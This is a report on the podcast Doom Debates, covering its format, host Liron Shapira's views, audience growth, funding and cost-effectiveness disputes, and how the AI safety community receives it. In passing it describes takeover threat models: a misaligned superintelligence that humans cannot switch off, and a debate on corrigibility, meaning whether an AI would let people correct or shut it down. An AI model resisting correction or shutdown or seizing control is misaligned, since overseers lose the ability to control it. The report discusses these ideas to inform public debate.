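# Doom Debates: its reception and influence among people who work on AI safety

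## What Doom Debates is and what it sets out to do

Doom Debates is a YouTube show and podcast about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur, started it in mid-2024 and hosts it. He thinks the chance of catastrophe is about 50%. In a typical episode, he talks to someone who thinks it is much lower, asks why, and tries to change their mind.

The show is about AI existential risk, the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. People who worry about it point out that companies are trying to build such systems before anyone knows how to make their goals match human ones (the problem of "alignment"). They argue that if the goals came out wrong, humans could not reliably switch off a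 system that plans better than humans do.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, like the odds a bettor would accept on a one-off election. There is no frequency to measure, since humanity has never gone extinct. Two people's figures are often hard to compare, because one may refer to literal extinction within a century and the other to a loss of control within ten years. People with a high P(doom) are called "doomers", a label that some of them resent but Shapira uses freely.

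Many of these arguments took shape in the rationalist community, the people and institutions around the online forum LessWrong. Its members try to hold beliefs as explicit probabilities and revise them when evidence comes in. Their central writer on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shapira found Yudkowsky's posts in 2007, as a 20-year-old student, and in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* he compared the experience to sitting in the hall while Beethoven composed. He still agrees with Yudkowsky on "just about everything of import" (*Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, 2026). The case he puts to guests is therefore largely Yudkowsky's, though Shapira is less certain of it.

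### From Twitter arguments to a show

For about fifteen years, Shapira thought AI was a problem for later decades. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he began arguing about the danger on Twitter. In August 2023, Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded a self-driving car company. Miessler (2023) enjoyed the debate but complained in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* that the two men never isolated what they disagreed about. Shapira debated Hotz a couple of weeks later, and some viewers told Shapira he had done better than Yudkowsky.

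That September he debated a group of "effective accelerationists", who hold that faster technological progress, including progress toward superintelligence, is always the best bet for humanity. The debate was held in live audio on X. Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) places it nine months before the show began, which puts the launch around June 2024. He had no professional standing in the field at the time. When the podcaster Theo Jaffee interviewed him in December 2023, Jaffee introduced him as the head of a relationship-counselling startup and one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety. Shapira later republished the interview as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*

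Shapira (2026) gave the fullest account of what came next in *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to a group of online video makers. He recalled joining PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants a treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI, and leading chants through a megaphone at its protests. He also spoke for the doomer side on Jubilee, a YouTube channel that stages arguments between strangers, and on the television host Dr. Phil's programme. He described all this as leading up to Doom Debates, but some of it probably happened after the show began, since Doom Debates' *Sitemap* (2024) places the post about Dr. Phil well after the first episodes.

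Shapira says other people's podcasts finally pushed him to start the show, which he jokes he could have named "Someone Is Wrong on the Internet, The Podcast". He kept hearing prominent guests such as the investor Marc Andreessen dismiss the danger of AI on the grounds that it is "just math", while the host went along with it.

### Debates, interviews and reactions

Episodes come in three main kinds. In a debate, Shapira and a guest defend opposing positions. In an interview, he mostly agrees with the guest and helps draw out their view. In a reaction episode, he plays or reads what someone has said elsewhere and responds to it. In *Arvind Narayanan's Makes AI Sound Normal* (2024), for example, he responds to an interview that Narayanan, a Princeton professor and critic of AI hype, gave to another podcast.

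Reaction episodes, in which the other side has no chance to reply, are a bigger part of the show than its name suggests. Of the 54 posts that Doom Debates lists for 2024, 13 have "Liron Reacts" in the title, and others are reactions without that label, such as one on the psychologist Steven Pinker's "flimsy arguments".

Shapira places every guest somewhere on a continuum between debate and interview, and describes many conversations with people he agrees with as 80% interview and 20% debate. Even in a hostile exchange, he has to do a good deal of interviewing to find out what a guest believes before he can attack it. He prepares heavily for some guests. Before debating the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI in 2008, he reread Hanson's work and recorded a practice episode in which he argued Hanson's side.

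The guests hold a wide range of views. Some are allies, such as Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI safety video maker Rob Miles. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defended a P(doom) of 99.999%, which is higher than Shapira's own. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave about 12%, as Shapira remembers it. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House, gave about 0.01%. Other sceptics include Hanson, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the economics writer Noah Smith and the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, doesn't fit well in either group. He signed the 2023 public statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but his episode is mostly about his expectation that AI will take people's jobs, not kill them.

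### The doom train

To find out where a guest disagrees, Shapira uses what he calls the doom train. The last station is a high P(doom). Each stop on the way is a reason for thinking the danger small, and a guest who accepts that reason gets off there. The version that Shapira used in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* has eleven stops, roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI is a long way off.
2. AI can't get far beyond human intelligence.
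3. AI can't threaten anyone physically.
4. Greater intelligence brings moral goodness with it.
5. Companies already develop AI safely enough.
6. AI's abilities will grow at a manageable pace.
7. AI won't try to take over.
8. Researchers can solve alignment for superintelligent systems.
9. Once they have solved it, peace will follow.
10. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will spare humanity anyway.
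11. Predicting doom is bad reasoning to begin with.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that they wanted to engage with people who fear AI but could find "no standard argument to respond to". Shapira's list answers this complaint by at least giving opponents something specific to reject.

An episode from early 2026 shows how the train works. The guest was Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, who said he had not read deeply on either side of the debate. In Shapira (2026), *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, he starts by giving human extinction from any cause less than a 1% chance over the next hundred years. He then accepts much of the argument for doom. He agrees that AI could far surpass the human brain, which evolved to survive and reproduce and reasons only as a secondary function, and that a capable enough AI could destroy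 humanity, most easily by manipulating people. He also rejects the idea that intelligence makes a mind good, because humans are the cleverest animals and they farm and kill the others.

Shapira asks why, in that case, Destiny won't give doom even a 1% chance over ten years. Destiny admits he is going on "vibes", because nothing he has seen AI do so far looks like a threat to humanity. Later he says he might get off because he hopes for a disaster that humanity survives but that frightens every government into acting, as he thinks Hiroshima and Nagasaki did for nuclear weapons. This reason is closest to the fifth and sixth stops on the list above. He puts the chance of such a warning in the next five to ten years at 15% to 25%, and thinks humanity would then have a 90% chance of getting AI under control.

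Shapira calls this a reasonable hope but says it depends on timing. Governments can shut down data centres, which are large and easy to find. He expects superintelligent AI to run on a laptop eventually, because the human brain uses only about twenty watts, and he thinks a warning would come too late after that. Destiny finishes at 5% over twenty years. His first and last figures are hard to compare, because the first was for literal extinction and the last was for "AI doom", a looser idea, and he had said all along that he was guessing.

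Going through the train's stops can also fail to reveal the real disagreement. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, put a probability on every stop, and his estimates implied a P(doom) of about 38%, but his stated P(doom) was 3%. The gap came from three general reasons for distrusting the result: past predictions of doom have failed, skilled forecasters expect humanity to be fine, and people inside AI companies and government seem unworried. He moved to 8% by the end, with most of the change coming after Shapira challenged those reasons. Shapira warned in the same episode that the stops overlap too much to simply multiply their probabilities.

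Shapira said in 2025 that a guest's P(doom) usually doesn't change, but that the episodes are worth making anyway because they record where each person stands. Eneasz Brodski, a rationalist podcaster who was interviewing him, said he had "train fatigue" and suggested going straight to a guest's one or two main objections. Shapira thought that was a good point.

### What Shapira himself believes

Shapira puts his P(doom) at about 50% over roughly twenty years, but he considers anything from 10% to 90% defensible. That range covers very different futures, from governments coordinating to stop AI to companies racing ahead as fast as they can, but a person who has to make decisions still needs a single number.

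Shapira has not always put the lower boundary of the "sane zone" in the same place, and he told Destiny it was 5%. In December 2023 he put the chance of doom at 50% by 2040, but by mid-2026 he was saying 50% by 2050. On the second occasion he defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held, which would include some outcomes where people survive.

Much of the other 50% reflects Shapira's hope that nobody builds superintelligence by 2040. He said his figure would rise to about 75% if superintelligence were certain to arrive by then. Assuming there is no doom without superintelligence, the two figures imply that he thought it was about two-thirds likely to arrive by 2040.

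Shapira says 50% partly because, as he explains, he wants to show how far he is from people who say 0.01%, whom he considers wildly overconfident. He has no quarrel with a guest who says 12%.

### Two aims, and three meanings of "reception"

Shapira says the show is meant to make more people aware that AI could cause human extinction, and to raise the level of argument by building a forum where public figures have to defend what they say about that risk. He thinks society has mostly lost the habit of debate, and that leaders of AI companies can choose friendly interviewers and never face an informed opponent. The two aims conflict a little, because a forum earns trust by being fair to both sides, and Shapira, who runs this one, wants one side to win.

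In a later appeal for donations, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira (2026) went further and described the mission as lowering P(doom) itself. The idea is that seeing experts and celebrities take extinction seriously makes it normal to do so, and policy can follow. A claim about effects in the world is much harder to check than a claim about viewers.

The show's reception can be divided into reach, reputation and influence. Reach is how many people watch or listen, and for how long. Reputation is what informed people think of the show, including those who reject its conclusions. Influence is what changes because the show exists, such as someone's considered opinion, a company's decision or a law. The show can have one without the others, since a large audience may learn nothing and an expert may praise an episode that changes nobody's behaviour. Shapira sometimes conflates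 reach with influence, as when he said in the 2025 conversation that his monthly watch hours felt "pretty impactful".

Shapira said the show will have succeeded when prominent people can no longer conveniently ignore an invitation to defend their views on it. As of February 2026, about one invitation in ten succeeded, and his public challenges to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had met with "total radio silence".

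## How large the audience is and what it costs to reach

Prominent people can ignore an invitation from Doom Debates partly because its audience is still small. In September 2026, Doom Debates reported monthly totals of over 20,000 hours watched on YouTube and over 10,000 podcast episode downloads. It estimates that people spend about 25 times as long watching and listening to Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show with a large following in the AI industry.

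Nearly all the audience figures come from Shapira. YouTube view counts are public, but only the channel's owner can see how long people watched. Independent evidence of the podcast's audience is slight. The *Doom Debates!* entry in Rephonic, a podcast database, lists 170 episodes, 70 ratings averaging 4.6 out of five stars, and one chart position, 201st among technology podcasts in Finland.

### Growth since 2024

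Shapira has given figures at irregular intervals and in different units:

| Date | Reported audience |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 640 YouTube subscribers; 25,600 views and 5,800 watch hours since the launch on 19 June |
| During 2025 | About 5,000 views per episode, up from 1,000 six months earlier |
| Mid-2025 | 30,000 watch hours, described as a monthly figure |
| Late 2025 | 40,000 views a month |
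| February 2026 | About 2,000 watch hours per video, with one or sometimes two videos a week |
| August 2026 | Over 20,000 YouTube watch hours and 10,000 podcast downloads a month |

The mid-2025 figure doesn't fit the others. Shapira told Brodski that the show had just passed 30,000 watch hours a month and was doubling about every three months. At that pace, it would have reached nearly half a million hours a month by mid-2026. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 40,000 monthly views he reported later in 2025, because each view would have had to last 45 minutes, and the 2024 average was 13.5. He may have meant the total since launch or been describing an unusually good month.

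Without that figure, the growth looks strong but slower. The show averaged roughly 2,900 watch hours a month in its first two months and over 20,000 two years later, doubling about every nine months. In 2024, Shapira said he would consider the project a disappointment if viewership went a year without growing by 50%, and it has grown much faster than that. He now thinks the audience could grow 10 to 100 times in the next one to three years. Growing tenfold in three years would be slightly slower than the show's growth so far, but growing a hundredfold in one year would mean doubling every eight weeks.

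The transcript of Shapira's February 2026 talk also gives 150,000 YouTube subscribers, though he may have said 15,000. None of the show's other figures support 150,000, which is hard to believe of a channel that was earning $400 a month from advertising and had 640 subscribers eighteen months earlier.

In the same talk he said that 96% of the audience was male and that 80% lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. He attributed the male majority to the rationalist community, which also started out very male, and expected it to shift as more famous guests attracted a wider audience. When one of the video makers suggested inviting more women, he agreed, but said that the few women available get many other requests.

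In August 2024 the average view covered about 15% of an episode, and Shapira says that at least half of viewers typically leave within the first minute. Those who stay seem unusually keen. Episodes in the summer of 2024 drew about 80 comments each. Shapira compared this with roughly 70 on most videos from the Dwarkesh Podcast, which had 218,000 subscribers at the time.

### Who pays for it

For the first year, Shapira worked unpaid and spent about $250 a month, mostly his own money, on clips and thumbnails. Then a viewer gave him one bitcoin, which he took as a sign to get serious. He hired a full-time producer, Ori Nagel, and had a studio built.

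Production now costs $150,000 a year, of which $120,000 is the producer's salary and $30,000 pays for interns and other outside help. Shapira lives on his startup and savings. He has taken no income from the show and has promised not to take any before the end of 2027.

Advertising and paid subscriptions bring in about $5,000 a year each. Shapira estimates that ads alone would cover production only if the show had 25 times as many views, about as many as Dwarkesh Podcast has. Donations have to cover the rest, and he decided early on that small ones wouldn't be enough. He asks viewers to give at least $1,000, and those who do can join a private discussion group.

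In August 2026 Shapira reported donations of over $200,000, including $150,000 from one viewer. By 3 September the total was over $250,000, and the largest donor's contributions had reached $200,000. The published breakdown lists 78 donors, 52 of whom gave $500 or less. It gives ranges for the smaller gifts, so the largest donor's share of the total could be anything from just over half to three quarters. The show's description of itself as "almost 100% viewer funded" is accurate, but it could not have operated on this scale without its largest donor.

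Institutions have given the show very little money. Shapira said in February 2026 that he had applied to a couple of funds and succeeded only with Manifund, a charitable funding website that also handles the show's donations. Manifund's own users had given a few thousand dollars, and most of the rest of the money there came from viewers he had sent to the site. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity that Tegmark co-founded, had expressed interest but given nothing, although Shapira knows Tegmark personally. Shapira was about to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, and by April he was helping to recommend grants in its 2026 round, as he said in *Doom Debates!* (2026). It is hard to tell from this whether funders think little of the show or give media work a low priority.

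The show had about $50,000 in the bank in September 2026, enough to last until the end of the year. Shapira (2026) told a donor that if the money ran out he would carry on alone, with fewer and rougher episodes and less prominent guests.

### The cost-effectiveness ranking

A donor who wants more people to understand AI risk could support a channel other than Doom Debates. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which Abramovitch believed was the first public attempt to compare the options. Abramovitch did most of the analysis. Chen works at Manifund, so the study came from the organisation that handles donations to Doom Debates.

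Abramovitch first estimated how much time people spent watching each channel. He wrote a program to collect the views and length of every video, then multiplied the two and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video, a figure he got from conversations with video makers. When a channel's owner sent him real data, he used that instead.

He then estimated what each channel had cost, counting equipment, editing, salaries and the market value of any unpaid work. He argued that unpaid work should count because someone who makes videos for free could instead earn money elsewhere and give it away, and because creators could otherwise look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. He subtracted income from ads and sponsors. He said that pricing unpaid time hurt Doom Debates "quite severely", as its host had worked for nothing.

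The last step adjusted for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or relevant talent counts as more. Qf measures how well a minute of video conveys an important message, with the average Rob Miles video set at 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Multiplying viewer-minutes by all three scores and dividing by cost gives quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar.

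The quality scores can matter more than the viewing data. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of Miles's videos at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles's audience a score of 12, because nearly everyone he asked about AI safety video makers named Miles first and a few said the videos had helped bring them into the field. That score raises the minutes per dollar from 32 to about 380. He gave Doom Debates 0.4 for Qf, slightly less than the 0.5 he gave The Cognitive Revolution, another AI interview podcast.

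Abramovitch found that good channels delivered 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Doom Debates came third from bottom.

### The argument over its place

The study appeared as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, and drew a long discussion there. Commenter Michael Dickens doubted that viewer-minutes were the right unit, because a person's hundredth minute on a subject probably matters far less than the first. He recalculated the ranking of ten channels in three ways, and Doom Debates came last each time.

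His first version measured views per dollar. Doom Debates got about 1, against 5 for the next-lowest channel and 36 for AI in Context, a channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. For the other two, he divided each channel's views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar by the average across channels, then combined the two ratios, using an ordinary average in one and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) in the other. Doom Debates scored 0.08 and 0.06 respectively, where an average channel would score 1.

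These three analyses use the same estimates, so they can't correct mistakes in them. But they show that Abramovitch's choice of unit favored the show. Dickens's numbers imply that Doom Debates had about 1/37 of the average channel's views per dollar but roughly 1/8 of its viewer-minutes per dollar, as one would expect from a show with 90-minute episodes and a small, loyal audience.

Abramovitch defended counting minutes by arguing that hardly anyone acts on a video under a minute long, while people sometimes act after a long podcast or a book. He thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly. If he is right, Dickens's view count undervalues Doom Debates, though the show still ranked near the bottom under Abramovitch's own method.

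Shapira objected that both rankings ignored growth. He said the same method would have made Nvidia look like a poor investment in its first year, because a project meant to grow spends heavily before it gets results. Comparing one show's first year with another's first ten therefore favours the older show. Dickens largely agreed. He thought most of the show's expected value came from the chance that it "blows up in the future", and that the rankings therefore underrated it.

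Many of the creators Abramovitch contacted wanted him to include their future growth. He had left it out because he thought their forecasts would be subjective and biased, and he wanted to measure what they had already achieved, as evaluators of global health charities do with programmes. He did say that funders should consider growth separately when deciding what to support.

That division of labour seems right. A donor has to guess at the future but also has to allow for all the young channels that never take off, and a creator is badly placed to judge whether his own will. Doom Debates has grown since the study but hasn't taken off as Shapira hoped. His February 2026 figures imply about 9,000 to 17,000 watch hours a month, so the audience at most slightly more than doubled by August.

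Chen raised a different objection, which applies even if the audience never grows. He told Shapira that interviewing Buterin was valuable because it made the field look more legitimate, put Buterin's views on record and gave him a chance to think about what to do. He compared it to a conference talk, which can be worth giving even if very few people hear it. Viewer-minutes miss such benefits, and the argument suits a show that seeks prominent guests. But a donor can't use it to tell which interviews were valuable unless someone checks what the guest or the few viewers did afterwards.

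Michaël Trazzi makes AI safety interviews and short videos, and his own channels had ranked poorly in the study. He argued that it overestimated how much of a podcast people watch. His most popular podcasts averaged 12%, not the 33% the study assumed, so he thought its podcast minutes were about three times too high. Abramovitch replied that he had started working out separate estimates for videos of different lengths, but stopped when creators began sending him real data. If Abramovitch did use 33% for Doom Debates, replacing it with Shapira's early figure of 15% would make the show's result worse.

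Other mistakes were larger. Trazzi said that Abramovitch's estimate of the time people spent watching his short videos was ten times too low. Using his own figures for viewing and cost, Trazzi got 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar instead of 18, although Abramovitch disputed the cost. Miles calculated that the study had understated his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold, mainly because it overestimated his funding and left out the videos he had made for another channel. Errors of this size could easily move Doom Debates above the channels ranked just ahead of it. Only larger errors would bring it level with AI in Context. However, that channel's result depended on a single hit video that cost about $126,000, and its team expected later videos to do less well.

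Trazzi also pointed out that watching is only useful if it leads to action. Siliconversations, a small channel, had made a video devoted to getting viewers to email their representatives, and about 80,000 views produced some 2,000 emails. Shapira rarely asks viewers to do anything so specific. In February 2026 he told the video makers that he didn't know which single action would help most, and that sharing the show was one of the most efficient.

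### Minutes per dollar in 2026

A rough update using the show's 2026 figures gives 96 viewer-minutes per dollar. Viewers watch 20,000 hours a month, or 14.4 million minutes a year, and the production budget is $150,000. This calculation is original to this report and does not come from Shapira or the study.

That treats Shapira's work as free. Abramovitch valued a year of work by the creator of AI Species, a popular AI video channel, at $100,000, and a year of work by the host of The Cognitive Revolution at $250,000. Adding either amount to the budget changes the result a good deal:

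| Costs included | Cost per year | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | $150,000 | 96 |
| Production and host at $100,000 | $250,000 | 58 |
| Production and host at $250,000 | $400,000 | 36 |

Subtracting the show's roughly $10,000 of income, as Abramovitch would, raises the first figure to 103 and barely changes the last. If people listened to each of the 10,000 monthly podcast downloads for 45 minutes, total time would rise by more than a third, but Shapira hasn't published how long they listen.

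These numbers are not directly comparable with the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch found for good channels, because his figures include the quality scores and these do not. The middle figure of 58 becomes about 140 with a Qf of 0.4, full marks for the message and the audience score of 6 that Trazzi attributed to other technical podcasts. It becomes 46 if the audience score is instead 2, the lowest that Abramovitch gave any channel. The study also spread each channel's costs over its past viewing, while these figures cover a single year at the show's current size.

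A safer comparison is with the price of buying attention, which Abramovitch calculated without quality scores. Paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes of viewing per dollar, and promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. Doom Debates gets several times more minutes per dollar than either, even counting a good salary for its host, and the estimates for the alternatives leave out the cost of making the videos.

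These figures are averages, but a new donor needs to know what an additional dollar would add. Shapira says he would keep making the show without donations, so some of the 14.4 million minutes would exist anyway. If he could get half of them working alone, the $150,000 spent on production would account for the other half, or 48 minutes per dollar. Nobody knows the real fraction, because the show's audience was already growing when it hired its producer.

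## Praise, criticism and influence among people in AI safety

Chen's point that an interview can be worth recording for a handful of viewers depends on who those viewers are and what they think of it. The easiest opinions to find are the nine endorsements on Doom Debates' fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. The show chose them to attract donors, so they can't be used to estimate how many people in AI safety dislike it or have never watched it. Two of the endorsers, The Cognitive Revolution host Nathan Labenz and Joe Allen of the political show *Bannon's War Room*, are broadcasters rather than safety researchers.

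### What admirers like about it

Labenz likes the show's guests. In December 2025 he rebroadcast Tegmark and Ball's debate about banning superintelligence on The Cognitive Revolution, as *Superintelligence*. He told his listeners "I generally don't like debates", but he thought Shapira was "making the format work" by getting Tegmark and Ball to discuss how likely advanced AI is to go catastrophically wrong. Labenz isn't neutral, since he had signed the petition Tegmark was defending and donated to Doom Debates soon after the rebroadcast. But he also thought Ball had made many strong points, including that it would be hard to turn the petition into a workable law. It speaks well of the episode that he recommended it even so.

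Other endorsers on the page praise the show's fairness. One commends Shapira for testing his own ideas as well as other people's. The most convincing endorsement comes from someone whose podcast appearance Shapira had criticized point by point in a video, and who called the video great, including the harshest parts.

Some donors value the show's clarity. One thanks Shapira for making Yudkowsky's ideas accessible. This donor considers Yudkowsky a genius but finds him hard to follow and too pleased with his own cleverness. Others are glad that the forum exists. In 2024 a commenter called ampdot thought it would let researchers tell the public about their worries without going through the culture of technology startups.

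Researchers' opinions of the show are easier to infer from their actions. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI that resembles the human brain, has been a guest twice. Max Harms and Jeremy Gillen used the show to debate corrigibility, which is whether an AI would let people correct it or switch it off. All three must have thought the show worth a few hours of their time, though perhaps only as a way to reach its audience.

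### How LessWrong receives the episodes

Shapira posts some episodes to LessWrong, under the username Liron. These are the ten he had posted between the show's launch and June 2026:

| Episode | Date | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with Yudkowsky | September 2025 | 93 | 21 |
| First interview with Byrnes | August 2025 | 53 | 1 |
| Highlights and analysis of the Hanson debate | July 2024 | 46 | 7 |
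| Harms and Gillen on corrigibility | November 2025 | 46 | 1 |
| The Hanson debate itself | July 2024 | 41 | 4 |
| Second interview with Byrnes | March 2026 | 36 | 8 |
| Interview with Carl Feynman | July 2025 | 31 | 2 |
| Interview with Jim Babcock | May 2025 | 30 | 4 |
| Response to an essay by Dario Amodei | February 2026 | 12 | 6 |
| Debate on whether P(doom) means anything | November 2024 | 5 | 1 |

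A post's points are its upvotes minus its downvotes, with votes from established members counting for more. All ten totals are positive, so on balance the members who voted wanted to see these posts. The totals don't include the number of voters, so the 5 points for the last debate, on rival theories of knowledge, could mean that few people cared or that many disagreed with one another.

Six of the ten episodes posted on LessWrong got four comments or fewer. Two essays on AI that Shapira wrote in 2023, before the show began, drew 23 and 26 comments, though their scores of 36 and 51 points were similar to those of the episodes. LessWrong members seem to approve of the episodes but find little in them to discuss. This may be partly because the episodes are long (the transcript of the Yudkowsky interview takes about an hour and a half to read) and partly because people who watch on YouTube can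 comment there.

### The name and the slogan

Trazzi gave the most detailed early criticism in 2024, while he was deciding whether to donate. He feared that a show called Doom Debates, which set doomers against non-doomers, would make AI safety look like an adversarial, apocalyptic cult rather than a technical field. He also thought Shapira spent too long on old thought experiments, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and too little on how current language models could become dangerous. He brought up a debate from before the show in which Shapira kept asking Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, the same question about his startup. Trazzi thought the question was fair but that repeating it made Shapira look uninterested in the answer.

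Shapira agreed with much of this. He called the Verdon debate his worst and said that people who work on policy consider "doom" an unserious word. But he found the name catchy and authentic and wanted to keep his early audience excited. He said he might switch to something like "AI Safety Roundtable" once episodes reached 50,000 listens. Episodes are still far from that, and he has kept the name. Trazzi watched more episodes and decided to donate some money, partly because nobody else was making reaction videos about AI risk.

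Shapira (2026) writes in *Why I Started Doom Debates* that some people feel the question "What's your P(doom)?" cheapens the subject, and that others use it to make fun of doomers. He responded by making the question the show's slogan and giving it a theme song performed by robots. He thinks most AI safety communicators neglect entertainment.

Ball's answer of 0.01% suggests a more serious problem, which is that a guest who feels obliged to give a number may give one he doesn't believe. Shapira then treats that number as a position to argue with. Ball later wrote on Twitter that he had made the figure up because he considers the concept unserious. Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, disagreed that it is unserious. He thought the exchange was one of the most interesting in the debate, and said that no argument could get his own figure below 1%. The question did show how far apart the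 two debaters were.

### Does the show just make people miserable?

Shapira cheerfully describes his work as fearmongering. He thinks people are far less afraid of AI than the evidence warrants, so someone has to frighten them. Brodski, who shares many of his views about AI, worried about the effect on the audience because he had seen people fall into deep depression after accepting the arguments for doom. He wanted a way to make the public take the problem seriously without living in panic.

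Shapira compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps the body fight an infection. He said that a public with a fever about AI would probably demand strict regulation of AI companies. He accused people of "recoil exaggeration" when they dwell on the harm done by warnings, arguing that a gun's bullet usually does more damage than its recoil. He asked Brodski whether he would snap his fingers if that would give 95% of the world's population a P(doom) of 95%. Brodski said he might not. He would happily do it if people could still raise their children and have barbecues with their neighbours, but he didn't know whether they could.

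Brodski's co-host, Steven Zuber, saw a weakness in the gun analogy, since a soldier with a gun has something to shoot at, while most people who learn about AI risk can't do much about it themselves. This is a problem for Doom Debates because the show rarely asks its viewers to do anything specific.

Shapira's best reply was that a small community that talks about the end of the world will first attract people already drawn to despair, so the people Brodski has seen harmed may be a poor guide to how the general public would react. Brodski accepted that this was possible, and noted that people carried on with their lives under the threat of nuclear war. Neither had data. A survey of viewers' mood before and after a few months of watching would help and wouldn't be hard to run.

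### The argument about violence

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Shapira and his guest that week, an accelerationist, both condemned the attack. Soon afterwards Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer who had spent 25 years building systems at companies such as Microsoft and Google. Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's language was violent and had helped cause the attack. Shapira completely disagreed, and defended doomers against the charge that they call for violence.

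Others blamed PauseAI for the attack. The attacker had used a chat server run by PauseAI's international organisation, and the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt had presented this as a link between him and the group. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, discussed this with Shapira a few weeks or months later in the episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said that the attacker had posted only a handful of comments, that moderators had warned him about one of them, and that he had never completed the steps to become a member. She added that if warning people about AI can inspire violence, so can falsely accusing her of directing it.

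Her argument shows that Weiss-Blatt's standard would also condemn Weiss-Blatt, but it doesn't settle whether hearing that a company may kill everyone makes a few people more likely to attack it. Alioto and Weiss-Blatt were not targeting Doom Debates, but the question matters for the show because Shapira presents Yudkowsky's case to a wider public and is a member of PauseAI US.

### Criticism from his own side

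Elmore also criticized Shapira after he invited her to make the case against him. He began the case himself by saying that he gushes about AI coding tools on air and that he owns shares in companies such as Google because he expects AI to make a lot of money before it ends in disaster. Elmore said that investing was "playing with fire" and that a stake in the bad future corrupts people morally. She also felt that debates can help the weaker side.

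Shapira defended talking about how useful AI is. He thinks critics who deny that it creates real value do harm by making AI seem less powerful than it is. Elmore agreed that these critics are wrong but worried more about people who say AI may kill everyone and then can't stop using it. She had criticised the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz far more harshly for much the same thing. When Shapira asked whether she was going easy on him because they had known each other for years, she admitted that she might be.

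Alioto is an engineer, and the other critics so far are broadcasters, writers or campaigners. They mostly criticize how Shapira presents the case for doom. A technical researcher would be better placed to judge whether he gets the case right.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Shapira's sharpest disagreement with the rationalist community was over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in September 2025. The book argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Shapira expected LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, to support it. The site's front page had a banner about the book, but the posts that members upvoted included many criticisms and quibbles.

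A week after publication, Shapira posted *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Shapira, 2025) on the site. Signing it meant agreeing that the book's thesis was at least "all-too-plausibly" right, that the world would be better off if the book became a huge bestseller, and that MIRI's work deserved more respect. Shapira believed most members already agreed. He wanted to create mutual knowledge, meaning that each member would know the others agreed, and so would any outsider who checked. He modeled it on the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which he still shows to people who tell him that nobody serious worries about AI.

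Shapira's post got 78 points and 34 comments, more comments than any of his other recent posts. Much of the argument was about whether such a statement belonged on LessWrong. Some people also objected to the wording. The first version gave the book's thesis as a chance of extinction of 15% or more, and Shapira switched to the book's own phrasing after a commenter pointed out that the book's claim is much stronger. One person replied with a 45% chance of an AI takeover and a 30% chance of extinction after a takeover, which multiply to 13.5%. That person was undecided about signing, even though most people would find a 13.5% chance of extinction terrifying.

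The main objector thought the plan would encourage groupthink. He argued that the 2023 statement worked because the public defers to eminent scientists, whereas hardly anyone outside LessWrong cares what its members think. He expected a list of supporters to persuade mostly other members, who would sign because others had and so make the list more persuasive. He wanted the site to remain a place "to think, not fight".

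Shapira replied that finding out what a community believes is part of thinking. He also denied that outsiders ignore LessWrong, but said that if they did, his case would be about half as strong. Meanwhile, he complained on Twitter that the site "crab-buckets" people, a reference to crabs in a bucket pulling down any that try to climb out. The objector thought this misrepresented his view, since he liked surveys and had nothing against mutual knowledge. He said he would probably have voted for a post that quoted the book's claims and asked members to mark each one true or false. When another member explained how to do that with the site's reaction buttons, Shapira added a poll.

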